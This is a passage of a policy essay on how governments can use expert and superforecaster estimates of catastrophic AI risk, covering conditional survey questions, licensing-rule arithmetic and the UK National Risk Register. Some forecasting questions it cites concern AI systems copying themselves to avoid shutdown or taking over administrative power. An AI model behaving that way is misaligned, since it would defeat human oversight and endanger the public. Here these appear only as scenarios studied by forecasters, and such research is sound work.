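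The available track records don't help much either. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 Tournament questions to have known answers, out of 172. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones.

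The AI specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI. They gave an 8.6% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the superforecasters gave 2.3%. But climate specialists did worse than superforecasters on the cost of green hydrogen in 2024. They expected $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups of specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. The AI result is therefore not enough to conclude that AI specialists are also better at judging extinction risk.

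### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect inflated answers. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief can make it easy to think AI might also end the world. In AI safety circles, stating a high p(doom) can show commitment to the cause. Forecasting also attracts many people from effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about existential risk. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares surveys of such groups to asking specialists in the philosophy of religion whether God exists and treating their answers as representative of all philosophers.

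Committed activists probably didn't produce the AI Impacts result, since respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median. But even these respondents had chosen to work on AI and may share an exaggerated idea of its power.

In the Tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Taking the median works because individual errors partly cancel out, so it helps less if nearly everyone errs in the same direction.

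The argument about scoring rules is less convincing. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an uncertain forecaster should choose the higher end of her range, but they note in a footnote that she does best under the rule by giving the mean. If she thinks 0.001%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right estimate, the mean is about 3.4%, far above the middle value of 0.1%. They suggest that the middle value better represents what she believes.

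To make a decision, though, an official needs the mean, as she does when researchers disagree. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that analysts can always reduce a range of probabilities to a single estimate this way. They wrote after Barack Obama's advisers had put the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from 30% or 40% to 95%. Obama said he found the discussion confusing.

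Scoring also fails to reward honest forecasts of extinction. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to deduct points, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should answer 0% whatever she believes. The Tournament avoided this problem by rewarding people for predicting each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably worry that participants in future tournaments will stay close to the published medians. Their estimates would then converge without anyone learning anything new about AI.

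### If nobody knows, nobody knows that it is safe

The most common objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which readers also raised in the comments beneath it, is that uncertainty undermines confidence that the risk is small as much as confidence that it is large. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* similarly argues that AI is too hard to predict for extreme confidence in either doom or safety. Hickman adds that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast.

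Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, though they find these less persuasive. Their main answer is that the burden of proof falls on people who cite high estimates, because those people want the government to restrict what others may do. If anyone proposed restrictions because the risk was low, the low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny.

This explains why they examine high estimates more closely, but it doesn't give a minister any reason to believe that the risk is low. It also doesn't support their claim that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. That claim is a prediction about an unprecedented situation, and it needs evidence as much as a p(doom) estimate does. They promised to argue for it in a later essay.

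### Reasons the public can examine

Even if the estimates were accurate, a government would still need to justify policies based on them to the public. Suppose it wants to stop companies from releasing powerful AI models for anyone to download and modify. Some businesses and researchers would lose a great deal, and they are entitled to ask why. If the government answers only that the median researcher said 10%, they have no reasoning to check. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

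In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) distinguish the probability of a claim from an analyst's confidence that she has a good basis for it. They point out that a jury, for example, shouldn't convict someone who is very probably guilty unless it also has sound evidence.

In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told George W. Bush that a Syrian reactor was surely part of a weapons programme. But his analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme, so he had to give that judgment low confidence. Bush's policy allowed him to attack first only if a threat was imminent, and he decided not to strike.

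Alexander agrees that a probability doesn't show how much someone knows. For example, a person should give heads a 50% chance both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. He thinks listeners can ask how much evidence there is. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts more responsibility on experts, arguing that they should tell decision-makers candidly what they do and don't know. That seems the better rule for government, because an official who reads a number in a briefing often can't question the person who produced it.

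Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people disagree, and how much further study is likely to change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of extinction rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable people disagree widely about them. The third part, whether further study would help, affects when a government should act. By spring 2011 Obama's analysts had run out of practical ways to learn who lived in the Abbottabad compound, and any delay gave bin Laden time to leave, so Obama ordered the raid. The Syrian reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, which gave Bush time to learn more.

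Months of argument in the Tournament changed few minds about AI risk, so another survey is unlikely to resolve much of the disagreement. Officials could learn much more from tests of new AI systems and investigations of accidents involving them.

Disagreement among AI experts may lead officials to put off a decision even when they have no prospect of learning more. In August 2016, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals hypothetical decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where hostages might be held. Significant disagreement among the analysts in the scenario raised participants' willingness to delay from 4.3 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, even when the analysts didn't expect further investigation to change their view much.

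The demand for public justification also leaves open who must provide it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI development as a freedom that the government must have good reasons to limit. But a company that builds a system that might kill people outside the company is imposing a risk they haven't agreed to. As Russell told the Senate forum, governments already expect the makers of medicines and nuclear reactors to show that their products are safe. No probability of extinction can settle whether AI developers should have the same duty.

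Policymakers can also justify a restriction without a probability of extinction. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal defended their testing bill by citing break-ins by AI agents, which investigators and the public could examine. Someone who thought the bill was a poor response could argue about evidence rather than about whose intuition to trust. The objection rules out using the survey median to justify a restriction, but not the restriction itself.

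### What a rough estimate can support

Officials need much less certainty to decide what deserves their attention than to restrict people's freedom. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent investigation and precautions. Asking five analysts to study the problem restricts no one's freedom, and a ministry would probably make the same choice at 1% or 10%. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners also prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely each one is.

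Governments can't study everything that someone finds frightening, so there has to be some lower limit. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. But AI already exists, and many of the people who build it are worried. Surveys can show how common this worry is, even if nobody can verify the probabilities that respondents give. Narayanan and Kapoor have little objection to estimates that only signal concern, but they think it would be more honest to state the concern in words.

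Calculating expected harm requires far more precise probabilities. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who takes even 1% seriously in such a calculation could end up supporting drastic measures, such as a halt to AI development, based on a guess.

If the calculation includes everyone who might ever be born, the loss is so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice. This reasoning has been compared to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything they would give up on earth. In the inequality *r* × *p* × *L* > *C*, a large enough loss *L* makes the size of the probability *p* irrelevant as long as it isn't zero. The survey's estimate then doesn't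 affect the decision, because 0.0001% would lead to the same conclusion as 10%.

An enormous loss also magnifies any mistake about *r*, a law's effect on the risk. Suppose a minister thinks a law has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps because development would move to a less careful country. On average the law lowers the risk by 0.2 points, which saves 16 million lives. If she changes the odds to 45% and 55%, the law on average raises the risk by 0.1 points, which loses eight million lives. Hardly anyone could justify choosing one set of odds over the other, so she can't use the calculation to decide whether to pass the law.

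A minister also needs to know what the forecasters assumed about government action. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that people would almost certainly deflect. The chance of extinction might be close to zero, but only because of the effort to deflect it, so cancelling that effort would be foolish. Similarly, a forecaster may give a low estimate for AI because she expects governments to regulate it, and a minister who cites that estimate as a reason not to regulate has misunderstood it. The commenter concludes that probabilities of extinction from AI are useless, because companies make their products controllable anyway and nobody can define a world without safety work. But forecasters could at least state whether they assume any new laws, which ministers can influence.

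Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have forecasters predict nearer milestones, such as AI's economic effects, and have governments choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and help on balance "even if the risk is negligible". Better protection of hospitals and power grids against hacking would probably qualify, since human hackers attack them too. This is good advice for choosing where to start, and a legislature divided over AI could agree on such measures without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

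But if a policy has to be worthwhile even at negligible risk, its other benefits must outweigh its whole cost. A minister who followed this rule would choose the same policies as one who was certain AI could never cause a catastrophe. She would reject every measure that was worthwhile only if the danger was real, including some clearly worthwhile at a risk of 5%. Another commenter asks whether the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high, and Hickman asks what range of risks Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. To answer either question, a minister would have to decide which probabilities to take seriously.

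## Survey questions whose answers bear on a policy choice

A minister choosing between two AI bills needs to know how each would change the risk. AI Impacts' median of 10% is the same whichever bill she picks, so she can't use it to judge which is better, or whether either is better than doing nothing.

The 10% also includes a guess about what governments will do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert panelist gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues saw such expectations affect people's estimates in spring 2023. Six worried participants lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention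 to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking how forecasts would change under different strategies. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, makes a fair case for unconditional forecasts too. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he points out that people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely say how big they think it is, and published forecasts give them an explicit starting point. Such forecasts help a legislature decide whether to discuss AI risk, but they don't help it much in deciding which bills to pass.

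### An invented licensing rule

Suppose a government is considering a rule requiring developers to have a licence to train the most powerful AI systems. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2035 at 10% without the rule and 8% with it. These numbers are invented.

If the experts thought the rule had an even chance of passing, they would answer an ordinary survey question with 9%. Someone who thought the rule useless, and put the risk at 9% either way, would give the same answer. So would someone who also gave the rule an even chance of passing but expected it to cut the risk from 14% to 4%. An official who sees only the 9% can't distinguish these three views, although they differ on how much the rule would reduce the risk.

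Now suppose the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, including the value the government puts on lives. Lowering its risk by two percentage points is then worth $40 billion. The rule is worth having if enforcement, compliance and delayed products cost $15 billion in total, but not if they cost $60 billion. At $15 billion, the rule breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.75 points, so the official only needs to know whether the effect is likely to be larger than that.

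The cost is also uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that scenarios with the same p(doom) can differ quite a lot in economic growth and welfare. Delaying AI by a year would cost more in a future where AI makes everyone much richer.

Nobody would know the two-point difference precisely either. If reductions of zero, two and four points are equally likely, the average is still two, and the $15 billion rule still looks worthwhile. But there is a one-in-three chance that the rule will have no effect and the government will waste the $15 billion. Learning the true effect first would avoid that loss, so the information is worth $5 billion on average. Waiting for it makes sense only if the delay costs less than that.

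An average can also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance, and proposes reporting "belief" and "plausibility" separately. If one side of a die certainly has a star and three others might, belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and its plausibility is 4/6. For the licensing rule, imagine that three experts in ten have evidence that it would do better than break even, two have evidence that it wouldn't, and five have no evidence either way. Belief would be 30% and plausibility 80%. An official could see from the 50-point gap that half the panel had no evidence, which a single figure of 55% would not show.

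People who disagree about the level of risk may still agree about the rule, depending on what kind of effect they expect.

| Expert | Risk without the rule | Risk if the rule removes two points | Risk if the rule removes a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 3% | 1% | 2.4% |
| Moderate | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Worried | 40% | 38% | 32% |

If all three expect a two-point reduction, they should all support a rule that costs $15 billion. If they agree instead that the rule would remove a fifth of the risk, the sceptic expects a reduction of only 0.6 points and should narrowly oppose it, while the worried expert would pay up to $160 billion. Agreement on the fraction is probably more common, because a person who puts the risk at 1% can't expect any law to lower it by two points. The level of risk people expect then still matters, but only for those near the break-even point. One sceptic in Rosenberg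 and colleagues' study thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response, since both were far too high.

If a survey asked one group of researchers about a future with the rule and another about a future without it, the answers would vary so much that a two-point difference would be barely distinguishable from chance, even with 1,300 people in each group. Asking everyone both questions is far more precise, but respondents who see the questions together may feel they ought to give different answers.

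### An event, a threshold and a date

Unless humans went extinct, it would be hard to tell whether the outcome in the AI Impacts question had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses events that an outsider could check. In its survey of May and June 2026, the panel asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The institute reports median answers of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for members of the public.

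Both specialist groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035. Combined with the experts' overall probability of 62%, this implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These figures are approximate because medians don't multiply exactly, but the 15% estimate is more useful than the overall 62% to a minister planning for one parliament.

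The threshold is low enough that a single plane crash caused by faulty AI software could meet it, so the 62% figure has little bearing on the risk of human extinction. It is more relevant to Anthropic's draft bill, which also set its casualty threshold at 50 people. Forecasts are easier to use when the event they predict resembles the one that would trigger a law.

The two halves of the threshold aren't equally severe, though. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to 50 deaths values each death at $2 billion. The MIT study of 272 experts paired the same sum with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. An official who compares the two studies may think they use the same threshold, but their death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000.

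The panel also forecast how likely a much worse event was, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It gave separate forecasts for slow progress up to 2030, where AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| By the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
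|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. By 2030, the increase is more than twelvefold, but from a very small base.

No government can simply choose slow progress. If a policy made the rapid scenario ten percentage points less likely and the slow one ten points more likely, the risk by 2100 would fall by about 0.8 points, based on these medians. This estimate assumes that the pace itself creates the danger, but the Institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

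Exact definitions can also miss what officials care about. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released them. Many officials would probably have considered it the kind of intervention the question was about.

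### Comparing two futures

The MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to a question about policy by asking experts to rate each of 24 risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual, and five of them more than 10% with mitigations.

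The changes in individual risks are more useful than a count like this, which depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a risk that falls from 11% to 9% is no longer counted, while one that falls much further, from 21.5% to 12%, still is. The study uses 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or above even with mitigations.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fraction removed |
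|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Over two-fifths |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Over two-fifths |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | Just under two-fifths |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | Nearly three-fifths |

A minister who ranked these four by level of risk would put races last, but ranking them by the size of the reduction would put races joint first with dangerous capabilities. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive version of the results, can show the change between the scenarios in a separate column, which makes this comparison easy.

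The study suggests that experts may have thought some risks easier to reduce, or that larger risks may have had more room to fall. The second explanation can't account for races, where the estimated risk fell as far as it did for dangerous capabilities despite starting lower. But the 95% intervals around the business-as-usual figures are wide, running from 12.0% to 21.6% for races, so the order of the risks is uncertain. The reductions also can't be added together, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a measure that stopped it would be counted twice.

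A more serious problem for policy is that the organisers did not specify the mitigations, so one expert may have pictured a hotline for reporting incidents and another a worldwide licensing regime. The organisers kept the description short because they feared that details such as a share of GDP would anchor the answers without meaning much to the experts. They acknowledge that this adds noise to the comparison.

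The description also assumes that the measures are cost-effective, so an official can't use the answers to judge whether they are. Because the study had no questions about which measures would work or what they would cost, it provides almost no evidence about what the sensible action is, though it provides fairly good evidence that these experts think sensible action would help.

The definition of a catastrophe needs the same scrutiny. The financial threshold was $10 billion in a pilot, but the organisers raised it to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The next level down still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fell between the two levels. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who objected that the scale counts losses even when AI is beneficial on balance. The panellist's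 example was 200 graphic designers who each earn $50,000 and lose a year's work. By the same reckoning, two million such people losing a year's work to AI would be a $100 billion loss and count as a catastrophe, just as a million deaths would.

Inequality and unemployment, at 11%, was one of the five risks that remained above 10% with mitigations. A minister can't tell how much of that 11% is for mass redundancies and how much is for something closer to social collapse. The study says its different kinds of harm may not be equivalent at each level, and suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

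### Naming the policy

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* was more specific. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

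The two measures therefore remove about two-thirds of the risk in that scenario. Reducing the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths by 0.85 points would save an average of at least 850 lives a year, which a legislator can weigh against the cost of screening. But the 0.4% is for both measures together, so if she is deciding only on the screening law, she needs a forecast for that law alone.

This is the best existing model for the licensing question, though its subject is easier. Epidemics have happened before, biologists understand how laboratories make viruses, and people know roughly what screening an order involves, whereas few have a comparable idea of what a licence to train AI would require.

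### Signs that arrive early

Officials can ask which events before 2100 should change their minds, since they can't wait until then to find out which forecasters were right. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't happen, she will raise her estimate to 29.7%. The value of information measures how much she expects her estimate to change, on average. Even an event that would change her mind completely has little value as an indicator if it almost certainly won't happen.

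In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this measure to look for better questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. The questions due to be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

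The factor of nine is very rough because there were only eight judges, and nearly all the questions were still weak in absolute terms. The researchers scored each question as a percentage of what a forecaster would gain from knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, scored 6.3%. The next best scored 3.6% and was about AI systems taking over administrative power by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A question about a famous bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test scored 0.3%.

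The most informative events, such as an AI system keeping 5% of the electorate from voting, may be the least useful as warnings, because lawmakers who waited for them would act late. Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that would probably come sooner, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. An official could also follow reported losses from cybercrime, which the FBI put at nearly $21 billion for 2025. LEAP's median expert expected losses of $35 billion in 2028 with slow AI progress and $50 billion with rapid progress, so the 2028 figure will give some indication of whether progress is slow or rapid.

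Early signs are unlikely to settle the argument about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would bring their views closer. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

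Part of the reason is that an indicator can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides predict different results. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic at 1%, and both see an even chance that the test will find the dangerous abilities. If it does, the expert will move to 30% and the sceptic to 1.8%, a gap of 28.2 points. If it doesn't, they will move to 10% and 0.2%, a gap of 9.8 points. The average of the two gaps is 19 points, the same as before the test. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction.

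A government can still act if the two sides continue to disagree. In this example, both would become more worried after a positive test and might then support stricter rules. The minister could publish in advance what she will do after each possible test result.

Forecasts of one early sign in biology can already be checked against a result. Active Site, a non-profit, had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and gave a randomly chosen group of them access to mid-2025 language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the people with language models completed the three main tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The median forecaster had expected 27% with language models and 12% without.

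After learning this, forecasters slightly lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates varied much less. They had also seen one another's forecasts, which may account for some of the agreement. Even so, their estimates converged more after this experiment than anyone's estimates of extinction risk did after debate.

The two biology studies give a reason to be careful with conditional forecasts. In the earlier one, the median expert said the annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Yet a different panel's median forecast for a similar outbreak was 0.3% later that year, before the laboratory results came out. The comparison isn't exact, because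 the second panel had more superforecasters and a slightly different question, but people may change their minds less than they say they will.

### Causes and reasons

A probability for each cause helps a government decide which department should act. LEAP's forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. An energy regulator, for example, can do much more about errors in the control of a power grid than about "future AI advances".

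But naming a cause can raise the estimate, as it apparently did when AI Impacts asked about losing control of AI, and a survey that lists many causes may repeat the effect for each one. If the MIT study's 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of producing a catastrophe within five years, even with mitigations, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. The study did not estimate a combined probability, and according to the study, the outcomes are probably correlated. The 34 to 163 experts who rated each risk all claimed knowledge of it, and people may worry most about the risk they study. Researchers could check for inflated estimates by also asking for one overall probability and seeing whether the estimates for individual risks are consistent with it.

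When forecasters write down their reasons, an official can see which part of a forecast she might know more about than they do. Both optimists and pessimists on LEAP thought that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one occurred. A minister who has been through a pandemic or a banking crisis may well be able to judge that better than a computer scientist.

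Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of such explanations. They also found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if a debate brought every expert to the same central estimate, much uncertainty would remain.

Experts' reasons also help separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. In the MIT study, experts disagreed about which groups AI would harm and about who was responsible for preventing it. Better evidence could resolve much of the disagreement about harm. The disagreement about responsibility depends partly on whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers build, and legislators have at least as much right to decide that as a panel of experts.

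### What an expert assumes about the rule

An expert has to understand both AI and licensing to say how far licensing would reduce the risk. Field found that many people highly skilled in machine learning knew little about AI safety, and they may know even less about how regulators recruit inspectors or how companies avoid inspection. The MIT panel included policy advisers and governance specialists, but the organisers chose people for their knowledge of AI's harms, not for experience of running a regulator.

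It may be better to divide the question between engineers and people who have worked in regulation. Suppose engineers judge that the tests required by a licensing rule would prevent 40% of the catastrophes that licensed developers might cause. People who have worked in regulation expect the rule to cover developers responsible for only half the risk, because the others will move abroad or evade it. The rule would then cut the total risk by a fifth, from 10% to 8%. Engineers who assumed that everybody would comply would have estimated the remaining risk at 6%.

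Even experts' answers can misstate a policy's effect, because governments often pass strict laws in response to something going wrong. If a survey asks for the risk "if the government passes a licensing rule", a careful respondent will consider why the government passed it, and her answer will reflect both the rule's effect and the bad news that prompted it. An example with two possible futures shows how large this distortion could be.

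| | Calm future | Alarming future |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this future | Two in three | One in three |
| Risk of catastrophe without the rule | 5% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the rule | 4% | 16% |
| Chance that the government passes the rule | 10% | 80% |

The licensing rule removes a fifth of the risk in both futures, lowering the average from 10% to 8%. But a government that passes the rule is probably in the alarming future, where the risk is higher, so the average risk is 13.6% when the rule passes and 6.5% when it doesn't. A forecaster who understood this perfectly would give those two numbers, and a minister who compared them would wrongly conclude that licensing doubles the risk.

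A low score can make an effective policy look irrelevant. One popular forecasting question that McCaslin and colleagues tested, about restrictions on computing power, scored only 0.13%. The forecasters may have thought restrictions wouldn't help, or wouldn't happen. Or they may have thought restrictions would lower the risk but governments would impose them only when the risk was high, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, so a legislator would be wrong to treat it as a judgment on whether restrictions work.

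Question writers can reduce the problem by giving the policy a cause that has nothing to do with the danger. For the invented licensing rule, they might ask:

> Suppose the legislature passes the attached licensing bill next month because of an existing coalition deal, not because of new evidence about AI. What is the chance that AI causes an event that kills at least a million people before the end of 2035? What is the chance if the bill instead fails because the coalition collapses over an unrelated issue?

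Because the vote is only a month away, respondents can't easily imagine new disasters happening before it. The bill would specify who needs a licence and what the tests involve, so everyone would be judging the same policy. Some people would probably ignore the coalition deal and still assume that legislators passed the bill out of fear. The organisers could find out how many by asking respondents to write down why they thought the bill had passed.

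## Fitting estimates into government risk procedures

Even when a survey asks about a particular event by a particular date, officials still need a procedure that can use the answer. Governments already have several procedures for assessing disasters whose probabilities nobody knows well. None of them could use AI Impacts' "10%" as it stands, mostly for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

### The UK National Risk Register

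The register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to Britain. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), each risk has an owner, usually a department, which assesses its likelihood and impact.

The owner starts by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario must be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because those threats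 change faster.

In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), each likelihood score covers a band of probabilities that officials treat as one level.

| Score | Likelihood: chance within the window | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
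| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The impact score covers essential services, the environment and security as well as deaths and cost. The bands are wide, so even a rough estimate can be usable. Officials also rate their confidence in each score, and they can show a risk as a line across several bands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 edition puts the likelihood of a digital outage between 1% and more than 25%. Estimates from the middle half of AI Impacts' respondents varied about as much, so disagreement alone wouldn't rule out using their estimates.

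The impact scale is a bigger problem because it does not distinguish between death tolls above 1,000. A disaster that killed 1,500 people and one that killed everybody would get the same score for deaths. Each existing level is about five times worse than the one before. If officials extended the scale at that rate, the death of everyone in Britain would score about 11.

### Converting a survey answer to five years

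Suppose researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% over ten years, and the risk is the same every year. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then 90% over ten years and the square root of 0.9, or about 94.9%, over five, so the five-year risk is about 5.1%. More generally, a probability *p* over *T* years becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*T*) over *t* years.

| Survey answer | Over five years | Score | Over two years | Score |
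|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 5.1% | 4 | 2.1% | 3 |
| 10% within a hundred years | 0.5% | 2 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 5% within a hundred years (AI Impacts' median in 2023) | 0.3% | 2 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10% with no date | Unknown | 1 to 4 | Unknown | 1 to 4 |

The same 10% probability scores a "4" if it covers a decade and a "2" if it covers a century. The "4" is borderline, because simply halving 10% gives exactly 5%, the boundary between two bands. Officials shouldn't read much into which side it falls on.

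A probability can't be scored on the five-year scale unless it comes with a time period. If the respondent meant the next ten years or less, her 10% scores 4. It scores 3 for a period between about ten and 52 years, 2 for one between 52 and 263 years, and 1, the level for the least likely risks in the register, for anything longer. AI Impacts' main question doesn't specify a period, so any of these scores is possible, and a bigger sample wouldn't show which is right.

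The two windows also make the survey estimate harder to use. A terrorist using AI to make a virus is a malicious risk, so the two-year window applies. An AI system that escapes control without anyone intending harm looks more like an accident, although it might behave like an attacker. The survey question covers both, so a department would have to split the estimate before it could score either.

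It is convenient to assume that the risk is the same every year, but this is doubtful for AI. The assumption suits asteroids, which are no more likely to hit the earth next year than this year. The danger from AI depends on what the systems can do, how widely people use them and what governments have done about them, all of which are changing. Perhaps nearly all the risk falls in the few years after someone builds a system that can outwit its makers. A 10% risk over ten years would then mean almost no risk in the first five years if that period falls in the second half of the decade, and almost the full 10% if it falls in the first half.

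The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives some idea of how much the assumption of constant yearly risk matters. In mid-2026 its median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Under that assumption, these figures imply about 0.12% and 0.6% by the end of 2030. The panel's own answers for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%, so the conversion overstated the risk for slow progress and understated it for rapid progress. These errors are small compared with the disagreement among experts, but organisers can avoid them by asking about five years directly.

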